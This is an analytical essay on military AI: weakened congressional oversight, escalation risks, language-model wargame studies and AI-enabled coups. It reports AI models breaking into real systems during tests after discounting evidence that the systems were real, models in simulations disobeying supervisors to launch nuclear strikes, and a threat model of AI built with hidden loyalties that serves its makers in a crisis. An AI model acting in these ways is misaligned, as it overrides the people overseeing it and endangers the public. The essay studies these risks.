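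The effect of the inner box, the opacity of the model itself, is harder to document. In the case of the school at Minab, senators complained about a report they had not received rather than an algorithm nobody could explain. So far, ordinary secrecy seems to be the main obstacle to oversight, and an opaque model would matter more once overseers got past it. Overseers also have to want to get past it, and Deeks points out that both American parties see AI as the key to competing with China, which gives members of Congress little reason to ask awkward questions.

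### The power over money

A legislature that cannot stop a war by law can refuse to pay for it, as Congress did when it tried to end Nixon's bombing of Cambodia. To use the same power on military AI, legislators need to know what they are paying for, but AI is hard to find in a budget because it is usually one component of something else. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. That sum covers a lot of hardware that isn't AI and leaves out the AI used in other weapons, surveillance systems and offices.

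Even careful outsiders can't produce a clear total for Pentagon spending on AI. The Brennan Center for Justice writes that the Pentagon has allocated at least $75 billion to AI-driven programmes since 2016. Toh and Ayoub's report gives a similar figure, but as a forecast of what programmes could cost. For example, it cites a contract for soldiers' headsets worth up to $22 billion, on which the Army had spent only about $1.5 billion by 2023. Neither overall figure includes secret programmes.

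The Pentagon increasingly buys new technology through a fast-track contract called an "other transaction" agreement. Congress created these agreements in 1989 so that universities and other newcomers could develop prototypes without the usual paperwork. Spending on them, not all of it for AI, rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. They are exempt from many competition rules, and contractors don't have to give the government certified cost data. About half go to groups of companies bidding together, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that this makes it hard to see which groups receive awards and what technology the money buys.

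Congress itself weakened much of this oversight. In 1962 contractors had to certify their costs on contracts above $100,000. Congress has since raised the threshold to $10 million and exempted companies that don't usually work for the military. The exemptions were meant to attract new suppliers and save time, and they do. But even a legislator who approved all of them may regret them when a system fails and nobody can say what it should have cost.

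Cheap weapons could also weaken Congress's power over war funding. Congress can stop a war by refusing to fund it because wars are expensive and the president has to ask for more money. If thousands of small drones can do the work of a bomber fleet, the armed forces may be able to run a long campaign from their ordinary budget, which is now about $1 trillion a year.

### Dependence on private suppliers

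Oversight is even harder when the armed forces don't fully understand what they have bought. Companies often keep the rights to their software, and fast-track contracts make this easier. In a 2022 review of its guidelines for responsible AI, the Pentagon's innovation unit found that contractors left out sensitive information and sometimes even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check, and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". By 2025 the unit had taken the guidelines off its website. Toh and Ayoub call the result a triple black box, because commercial secrecy adds a third black box to the two Deeks describes.

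Independent testing could make up for some of this, because testers can count a model's mistakes without knowing how it works. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that target-recognition software developed under Project Maven correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow. Soldiers were right 84% of the time. A target-recognition system that the Air Force tested in 2021 detected missile threats only 25% of the time when the pictures came from an unfamiliar angle. Newer systems may do much better, but only tests can show that, and Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees testing for 268 major weapons systems.

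Suppliers have begun to take on oversight of the kind of AI they sell. The Pentagon asked Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop the framework for testing such models, and industry leaders want the right to certify their own software. American aviation regulators gave Boeing a similar right, and experts believe this contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

A supplier's revenue is a poor guide to its influence over military decisions, because a cheap program that all the commands use to choose targets is harder to replace than an expensive aircraft that one of them flies. The military still spends far more on its traditional suppliers. In 2025 Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion from defence contracts and Palantir earned $903 million. The Army has combined 75 separate contracts with Palantir into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

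A supplier can also restrain the armed forces. Deeks lists technology companies among the unconventional checks on the government, along with allies and state and local authorities. After the military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over whether the company could forbid using its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not accept any company rule that might limit lawful uses.

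Patel doubts that the companies will be much of a check, because they campaign for wider military use of AI and against regulation. Such a dispute also raises a problem of principle, because a win for Anthropic means a private firm has limited what an elected government can do, while a win for the Pentagon leaves the limits to laws that Congress has mostly not written. Congress has at least started to address the contracts by ordering the intelligence agencies to draft model terms that reduce their dependence on proprietary technology, according to Tech Policy Press.

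### What courts and journalists can still see

AI can't weaken the courts' control over the armed forces much, because American judges rarely exercise it. Courts can declare an operation illegal, order the government to hand over documents and award compensation, but American courts almost never do any of this for the conduct of war. They have not defined "hostilities" since 1973, and Koh quotes one court that considered the question a matter for "political decisions made by the President and Congress".

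It could do more damage in surveillance cases, where a court does have a regular role. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some surveillance of individuals and reviews the general rules for a programme that targeted nearly 300,000 foreigners abroad in 2024. If AI chooses whom to watch, the judges need to understand how. Deeks expects them to demand a system's training data and error rates. Patel isn't sure the judges would, and suggests that Congress require the government to provide this information.

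Journalists cannot give orders, but they have provided much of what the public knows about military AI, including reports of the Maven tests and of ignored warnings before the strike on Minab. Publicity sometimes works, and Deeks describes two cases in which public pushback made agencies change their plans for AI.

AI makes reporting on the armed forces harder in three ways. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, so a newspaper that asks how an algorithm works may get nothing. Public databases of contracts leave out classified work, and the Pentagon removed some surveillance contracts from them between 2024 and 2025. Third, automation leaves fewer people in a position to tell a reporter that something is wrong, or to refuse to go along with it, because Maven lets a small team do the targeting work of a far larger one. No study has yet measured whether leaks are becoming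 rarer.

### How Deeks would restore oversight

Deeks mostly wants to adapt methods that Congress already uses for other secret activities:

- A framework law would set limits on high-risk uses of AI in national security and ban AI from nuclear command and control.
- Agencies would report to Congress on their AI, as they do on covert action and risky cyber operations.
- The government would have to notify Congress of certain AI decisions, much as the War Powers Resolution requires for hostilities.
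- A joint committee of both houses would specialise in AI.
- Agencies would practise "radical transparency", explaining publicly why they use AI and how they keep it lawful.
- An independent board of experts with access to secrets would review the systems.

Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the old reporting models suit AI. A covert operation is a single event that someone can report, whereas an AI system that helps run a battlefield may work around the clock and affect thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which decisions it wants reported, and its members might not understand the reports. Public explanations could be boilerplate. The Libyan and boat cases suggest that government lawyers could also interpret a duty to report "high-risk" AI narrowly.

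The expert board looks like the most useful of these proposals because it deals with both boxes at once. Its members could have the clearance that outside scientists lack and the technical knowledge that most legislators lack. But it would need money and staff, and Patel notes that the administration is making sweeping cuts to oversight offices. Toh and Ayoub propose giving Congress its own technical experts and having the Pentagon negotiate for enough data rights to audit what it buys. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) report in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that senators were working on restrictions in July.

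### Is AI really the cause?

Presidents were avoiding Congress long before AI was useful, even when American soldiers were dying. In 1983 the Reagan administration denied that marines in Lebanon were in hostilities, although attacks had killed four of them and wounded dozens. Some 1,900 troops landed in Grenada that year and nearly 20 Americans died, and again the government did not acknowledge hostilities under the law. In Somalia in 1993, more than two dozen American soldiers died in ground combat, and the government did not apply the 60-day limit there either.

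This history is a good reason not to blame AI for the weakness of the law. When the law failed to restrain a president, the deaths of soldiers could still make a war politically damaging. The United States planned its withdrawal from Somalia after 18 Americans died in one battle, although Walsh and Schulzke cite research showing that public support had already fallen. Uncrewed weapons weaken that political restraint. The history suggests that this is where AI could do the most harm, because the country's legal restraint is already weak.

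Another objection is that machines could make oversight easier. Software can record every input, recommendation and change, whereas a human decision may leave no trace except in someone's memory. Public Citizen notes that the Pentagon's 2020 principles call for AI that is "traceable" and auditable. A listener at one of Deeks's talks argued similarly, in Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), that engineers can build systems that provide reasons for their output on request.

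The reasons a system gives are more output that someone has to check. Logs are more useful, since they can show what a reviewer saw and for how long. With good logs, a committee could know more about a strike in 2026 than earlier committees learned about one in Vietnam. But the armed forces or their suppliers hold the logs and can refuse to share them. Patel's example of the surveillance court is encouraging, because Congress made the government review the court's important secret rulings for release, and the redacted versions taught the public a good deal about how the surveillance programmes worked.

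Critics could also object that the president, being elected, is a democratic authority too. Voters choose a commander-in-chief partly to act quickly, and legislators can use their powers for party advantage. In 2011 the leaders of both parties in Congress said at various points that the Libyan operation complied with the law, and by Koh's count officials had taken part in more than ten hearings and thirty briefings. On this view, a president who uses AI to act faster and put fewer soldiers at risk is doing what voters want.

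An election gives a president the right to command the armed forces, but voters can only judge operations they know about, and only at the next election. A president in a final term will not face them again. The argument is therefore stronger for Libya, which Congress and the press could follow week by week, than for secret operations in which the use of AI is not disclosed. It is also weaker than it seems, because the Constitution gives an elected Congress, not the president, the power to declare war.

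Many states with military AI lack such oversight. China and Russia have no independent legislature, courts or press able to stop their armed forces, so AI can't weaken those controls there. Western arms companies conclude from this that democracies must adopt AI faster. A 2023 essay in Just Security counters that democracy is slow by design, and that a country which drops public scrutiny to keep up gives up part of what it wants to defend. Some of that scrutiny takes time, and Deeks accepts that China faces fewer legal limits on military AI. But publishing a list of AI systems or keeping a testing office fully staffed would barely slow an army down.

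## Could military AI start or widen a war that no leader chose?

A legislature has no chance to refuse a war that grows out of a malfunction, a false alarm or a misunderstood manoeuvre, because nobody asks it for authorisation first. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of unintended escalation. In inadvertent escalation, a leader acts deliberately but on wrong information. In accidental escalation, a combination of human and machine failures sets off weapons without a properly informed decision. In catalytic escalation, a third party tricks two states into fighting each other. AI could also encourage intentional escalation, by leading a state to believe that it would win if it struck first.

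Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely, only the first of which involves AI making a nuclear decision.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| AI makes nuclear decisions | Software authorises a launch, or picks the targets after a launch order, and nobody reviews it |
| People decide under more pressure | Commanders rush because they believe the enemy's AI is fast, whether or not it is |
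| AI fails in supporting systems | A fault in a power grid cuts off a command centre |
| False information spreads | Faked video convinces a government that an attack has begun |
| AI helps hackers | An intrusion into a military satellite looks like preparation for a nuclear strike |
| AI exposes hidden weapons | Sea drones track the submarines a state relies on to retaliate |

### Faster than a phone call

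Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats. One navy's boat speeds towards a boat from the other navy to identify it. The second boat's software classifies a fast approach as a threat and switches on its targeting radar. The first boat's software treats targeting radar as a sign of imminent fire, and shoots. Missile batteries on shore, linked to the boats, also fire. Within a minute both navies have losses, although every program followed its rules and no person decided to fire.

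Diplomacy is too slow to stop this kind of escalation. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in translation. A hotline reduces that to minutes, but the exchange in the strait would be over before anyone could use it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports concern that such chains of reactions could cause "flash wars". The stock market's Flash Crash ended after an exchange paused trading for five seconds, but nobody has the authority to order a similar pause for both navies.

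The loss of a few drones does not amount to a war. After the first minute, leaders can decide to stop, and they would have good reason to. The danger is greatest if something in that minute makes stopping difficult, such as the deaths of sailors or a belief that a second attack is coming.

Machines may also misread signals. States in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do, for instance by turning a ship around or leaving bombers on the ground. RAND, an American research organisation, explored this with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its lead author, Yuna Wong, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that in the game China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND concluded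 that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate.

To show resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is worrying because it hands control to software when a mistake would do the most damage. But this was one exploratory game, in which people imagined how future machines would fight. It shows that experts find the mechanism believable, but provides little evidence of how often it would occur.

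Clearer rules for uncrewed craft could help prevent such a war. After another tabletop game, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, the experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused, Breaking Defense reports.

### One officer and five missiles

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in a Soviet bunker, monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American missile launches. A siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on the screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The computers then reported four more missiles. Petrov could not fire anything himself, but his report would go to the people who could. He told them it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. He thought the United States would not begin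 a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed an attack. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Besides the satellite data, Petrov used his own idea of how a real attack would begin and his sense of how far to trust a new machine. Programmers could turn the first into a rule that software should ignore any attack of fewer than ten missiles, but an enemy who discovered the rule could send nine.

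This story supports only limited conclusions. Petrov's superiors might have doubted the alarm too, and nobody knows whether a different report would have led to a launch. If the attack had been small and real, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion. Even if ten such nights had all ended well, that record would be statistically compatible with an error rate of about one in four. The record is also biased, because a false alarm that caused a nuclear war would have left few survivors to document it.

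AI could make a job like Petrov's harder even if a person still does it. A language model might summarise the evidence for the officer on duty and write that three sources confirm the launch, when all three relied on the same satellite. The officer would have less reason to doubt the warning, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many people would accept the summary.

### Hidden submarines and false data

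Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still use to retaliate after an attack. Suppose a state relies on four submarines, and a rival has a 10% chance of locating each one on a given day. If those chances are independent, the rival locates all four on one day in 10,000. If AI raises the chance to 50%, the rival locates all four on one day in 16. If the AI method also finds either all four or none on any given day, the rival locates all four on one day in two.

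A rival that can locate a submarine may still be unable to sink it, let alone sink four at once. But the state that owns the submarines doesn't know its rival's real capabilities and may act on its fears. It might put its missiles on higher alert, let more officers launch them or, in a severe crisis, fire them before it loses them. Experts convened by RAND expected AI to have this kind of effect, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). They also worried that commanders might launch a strike on the advice of an AI assistant that someone had fed wrong information.

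*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. If so, the danger is probably greatest where a state has few nuclear weapons and hides them badly, rather than between the United States and Russia, which have many weapons in many places.

Tampering could cause a war even if the attacker never gained access to a weapon. Many satellites and communication links carry both ordinary and nuclear messages. If a spy breaks into one to read about troop movements, the state that discovers the intrusion may think the spy is preparing to disable its nuclear forces. Such attacks are hard to trace quickly, so a third country could also stage one and let two rivals blame each other. AI makes attackers faster and more skilled, but it may also help defenders, and Maas and colleagues leave open which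 side gains more.

### Real or simulated?

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked satellite and radar data, found no missiles and stood down within minutes.

In 2026, AI models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated ones. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

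Armed forces hold exercises constantly, often with the same screens, networks and message formats they would use in a war. An AI agent that wrongly treated a real operation as an exercise might do things that nobody had authorised for real use. The 2026 incidents make this a practical concern, because the models gave too little weight to available evidence that the systems were real. The incidents are weaker evidence about weapons, because testers had given the models hacking tasks to carry out, and because military systems normally have physical locks and separate authorisation codes that a website doesn't.

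The incidents also complicate the study of AI in simulated wars. If a model can mistake a real system for a game, it may also behave differently in a game than in a real crisis, and researchers can only observe the game.

### Language models at war

In early experiments, language models were quick to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days. Every day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated in sudden, hard-to-predict ways, though they rarely launched nuclear strikes. Most escalated this way even when the simulation began in peace.

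But people escalate in wargames too. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts in 48 teams a crisis near Taiwan to manage, and had three GPT models simulate similar teams. Of 21 possible actions, the oldest model chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while the newest matched them on only nine. Some differences made escalation more likely, such as the simulated teams' greater readiness to let an AI weapon choose targets, but these teams were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. Their discussions were oddly harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

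Another Taiwan exercise had the opposite result. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, December 2024) compared a human team playing the US National Security Council with an AI version. The humans consistently escalated, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent simulation. In each of 21 games, two AI models played the leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

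Claude escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

Payne also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. Only that player was told it was a mistake. All-out nuclear war began three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and an accident turned each into all-out war. The same accident during a diplomatic protest would have mattered far less. A leader who escalates close to all-out nuclear war to frighten an opponent therefore also risks starting one by accident.

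These results come from few games, and some features of the design may have encouraged aggression. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline, but those games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may explain some of the erratic play.

A military AI could more directly start a war that no leader chose by disobeying orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes 2025 simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and carried out nuclear strikes. The tests covered 12 models, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

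### Why the same model gives opposite answers

Two studies from August 2026 tested models on a single decision instead of a whole game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models in crisis scenarios, with five possible responses ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) put nine models in the last round of a board game, against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics.

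GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and in Payne's games, with very different results:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game, no deadline | Tactical nuclear use or beyond in 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use or beyond in every game |
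| Touchent | Last move, no possible retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

The results are not directly comparable, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. Even so, how aggressive GPT-5.2 is depends mostly on what the designers reward and which facts they mention, so it makes little sense to ask how aggressive it is in general.

Details with no military meaning, such as language, can matter as much. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs when it was already winning, and in none of the Japanese ones. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese, it often brought up moral costs that the prompt had left out. Five of the other models launched most of the time in every language.

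Jensen and colleagues asked models the same crisis question five times, and all five answers matched only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. An aide who dislikes the first answer could ask again until the model gives the answer the aide wants, and then show the general only that one.

The models' choices also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Real differences in nuclear doctrine may explain some of this gap. But a staff that used such a model to predict North Korea's next move might expect nuclear escalation too often and prepare for it in a way that looked threatening.

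In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) see the models' sensitivity as encouraging. They reran part of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with a small model from the company Mistral. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57%, and nuclear actions fell to zero. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models in national security are premature.

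The finding is useful, but the study tested only one model, and the countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. The fix is also just an instruction, so someone can easily delete it or word a question in a way that overrides it. Making answers less random doesn't make them more cautious. In Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini was the most consistent model on crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

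These simulations don't predict what would happen in a real war. A real AI adviser would work with secret intelligence, particular instructions and a staff who might ignore it, and newer models have replaced many of those tested. Human players are also an imperfect guide, since nobody dies if they make a mistake. The simulations are much better evidence that a model's advice can change for reasons its users don't notice. Armed forces should therefore test the exact system they plan to use by asking it the same question many times, in several wordings and languages.

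### Better warning and more time

AI could also prevent the kind of false alarm that Petrov faced. Within seconds, it could compare satellite images with radar, the weather and the angle of the sun, and report that a supposed launch looked like a reflection. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, assessing the warning takes ten minutes and carrying out an order takes another ten, the leader has ten minutes to decide. If AI halves the assessment time, the leader has 15.

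The extra time helps only if the leader can use it to decide. Planners might use the five minutes to prepare more strike options, or a rival might take them away by deploying faster missiles. Warning software is also hard to test. Engineers can count its false alarms on ordinary days, but they cannot measure how often it would miss a real nuclear attack. They have to test it on simulated attacks, and a real one may be different.

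Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep control. The power to launch is the greatest power many of them have, and a dictator who doesn't trust generals is unlikely to trust a machine that generals or foreign hackers could alter. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues likewise found few states interested in automating launches, though this leaves open what makes such promises binding.

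The Soviet Union came closest to an exception with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once officers had switched it on in a crisis, the system would launch the country's missiles semi-automatically, with a small number of people still involved, if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to act on an uncertain warning. But it also meant that a false sensor reading during a communications failure could have brought the country close to launching by accident.

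These are good reasons to think that leaders won't hand launch decisions to AI soon. They apply much less to the other five routes, in which a human still gives the order, but in a hurry, on false information or for fear of losing the country's weapons.

### Could drone swarms do it instead?

Some researchers worry that large swarms of drones that coordinate their own movements could become weapons of mass destruction. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimates that small lethal drones could cost as little as $100 each. If half of them reached a victim, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones, or $20 million, which Aguirre doubles to $40 million to allow for delivery. At the same rate, killing a million people would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

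Maas and colleagues count a million deaths across several regions as a global catastrophe, but they consider such a catastrophe unlikely in the near future. They doubted that factories could make enough lethal drones, and cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in ten years. Production is now largely no longer an obstacle. Ukraine alone bought more than a million small attack drones in 2024.

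The other barriers have weakened less. Small drones don't fly far, so someone would have to bring two million of them close to the victims without being noticed. Defenders would also learn to jam or shoot them. Terrorists would struggle to prepare an attack of that size in secret. A government that wanted to destroy cities could use nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful. A government without nuclear weapons might find a swarm easier to build, but it would still face retaliation. Alexey Turchin, another researcher whom Maas and colleagues cite, thinks swarms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence by themselves, though they could contribute to a collapse in a very large war.

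### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

Nuclear war could kill enough people to make recovery doubtful. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, later recalled estimates of up to 600 million deaths worldwide. Even that many deaths would have left most of humanity alive, so the argument that nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe depends largely on what happens after the attacks.

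The main mechanism is nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight, and crops would fail far from the fighting. According to research that Maas and colleagues cite, even a war with about 100 bombs could cut American and Chinese harvests of maize and wheat by 20–40% for five years and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. A war between the United States and Russia would be much worse.

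Scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, and no experiment can settle the question. The severity depends on how much of a modern city would burn, how high the soot would rise and whether the attackers aimed at cities. Politics has also influenced the debate. In 1985 the Reagan administration said publicly that it had "very little confidence" in predictions of nuclear winter. Privately, a Defense Department employee wrote that the government and scientists "ought to be a bit chagrined" that they had not thought of the smoke.

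Recovery is even more uncertain. Some analyses conclude that humanity would probably survive even if more than 90%, or more than 99.99%, of people died. With today's population of a little over eight billion, a 90% loss would leave about 800 million people, roughly the world's population in 1750, and a 99.99% loss would leave about 800,000, scattered across the continents. Others reply that the survivors might slowly die out, or rebuild a society with much worse prospects. Either outcome could count as an existential catastrophe, though the second would only if humanity lost most of what it could have achieved.

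The spread of AI could help or hinder recovery. A collapsed economy couldn't supply the electricity and chips that data centres need, so if farms, hospitals and power companies could no longer run without AI, survivors would have to relearn the work while they were hungry. But a model stored on a few surviving computers could teach people how to make fertiliser or repair a generator after everyone who knew how had died.

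## Could AI help a few people seize and keep power?

One of the three end states, permanent rule by a few, could happen without a war. Until now, anyone trying to seize power has needed thousands of soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and some have refused. If AI did their jobs, rulers and plotters would no longer have to worry about people refusing.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

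On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in communist East Germany, where 8,000 members of the security forces faced them, according to *9 October in Leipzig*. The police chief saw the size of the crowd and suggested a retreat. The ruling party's acting secretary in the city couldn't reach the country's leader, Erich Honecker, by phone and, without permission, revoked the order to break up the march, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*.

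In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin and a large crowd were defending the Russian parliament. The Alpha special forces refused to fire on them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), and Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup* says ordinary soldiers refused too. These refusals did not amount to a mutiny, since the generals had moved their troops into the city as ordered, several had helped plan the assault on the parliament, and few units changed sides. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, called off the assault after hearing how many people were in the way.

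In a more recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. The Diplomat (2025) reports that a colonel refused three times to let helicopters carrying special forces into Seoul's airspace, which delayed them by over 40 minutes. According to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, a lieutenant colonel ordered to drag out lawmakers responded passively, and the deputy head of the intelligence service ignored an order to help with arrests. Enough lawmakers got in to vote against martial law, which ended six hours after it began. Others obeyed their orders, including the national police chief, whom the Constitutional Court later removed for carrying out orders he knew to be unlawful, according to Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial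 law involvement*.

### Why coups succeed or fail

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is less a test of conscience than a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are going to do. The book draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said that they joined the side they expected to win, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

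This explains why plotters hurry to a radio station to announce that they have already won, and why coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. It also explains why the plotters in Moscow cancelled their attack. They had far more force than Yeltsin, but his side spread the message that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who became almost certain that their troops would disobey.

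The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the general theory but thinks that Singh underrates beliefs and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Tokyo in 1936, more than a thousand rebel soldiers held much of the city centre, and some senior officers were inclined to support them. The emperor then ordered the army to crush them, and their support collapsed because the soldiers considered him divine. In Turkey in 2016, plotters announced their victory on television, in line with the theory. President Erdoğan then addressed the country through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

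On either account, plotters fail largely because they can't be sure who will obey them. Machines that reliably obeyed would remove that uncertainty. They would not wait to see which side other units joined, and a crowd or an emperor's broadcast would not change their behaviour unless someone had designed them to respond to it.

Human soldiers are not a dependable safeguard either, because they also carry out coups. Between 1950 and 2000, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia had at least one coup attempt, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Soldiers who refuse orders can also seize power themselves. In October 2025, an elite army unit in Madagascar told other units to refuse to shoot protesters and then claimed control of the armed forces, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025). One of the unit's colonels became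 president within days.

### Three ways to do without cooperation

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take over a state, including an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

The most straightforward way is for a president or general to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Much of this could happen openly, one department at a time, and each replacement could save money. If software that always accepted the president's orders had controlled Seoul's airspace in 2024, the helicopters would have arrived 40 minutes earlier.

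The head of an AI company, or a few insiders, could build AI systems with hidden loyalties. These systems would serve every customer normally and pass security tests, but take their makers' side in a crisis. Nobody outside the group would know about the loyalty, so nobody would resist beforehand. Since AI increasingly helps to build its successors, a hidden loyalty in one generation could pass to the next.

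The third factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Suppose only a handful of executives or officials could use AI that outperformed human experts in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. They would have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff, without the risk that its members would resign or talk to a journalist. They could use this advantage to gain influence gradually, well before they controlled any soldiers.

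An invented example shows what replacing people does to the odds. Suppose that a plot needs the cooperation of ten commanders, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If ten copies of one AI model hold those posts and always make the same choice, the chance of a refusal is only 20%. This comparison overstates how likely human officers are to refuse, because Singh argues that they don't decide independently. A broadcast that convinces all of them that the coup has succeeded could bring the chance of a refusal close to zero.

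The first factor has the most support, because armed forces already want obedient machines and no one has to keep a secret. The other two require either a successful deception or a long lead over everyone else. All three depend on AI taking over much more of the use of force from people, who still carry out the orders that matter in a coup, such as an order to hold a parliament building.

### Why such a regime might last

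Dictatorships usually end because people inside them stop cooperating, another country defeats them, or the ruler dies and the heirs disagree. AI could help a dictatorship survive each of these threats, though not equally.

Surveillance has always needed a lot of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. AI could let a government watch more people with far fewer staff, leaving fewer who might defect or sympathise with a neighbour. But the Stasi knew a great deal about the protesters in Leipzig, and the regime still fell because its officials would not use force on the crowd. Surveillance therefore protects a ruler mainly when there are forces willing to act on it.

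As in gradual disempowerment, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes needs their consent less. If it doesn't need them as soldiers either, mass desertion would do it little harm.

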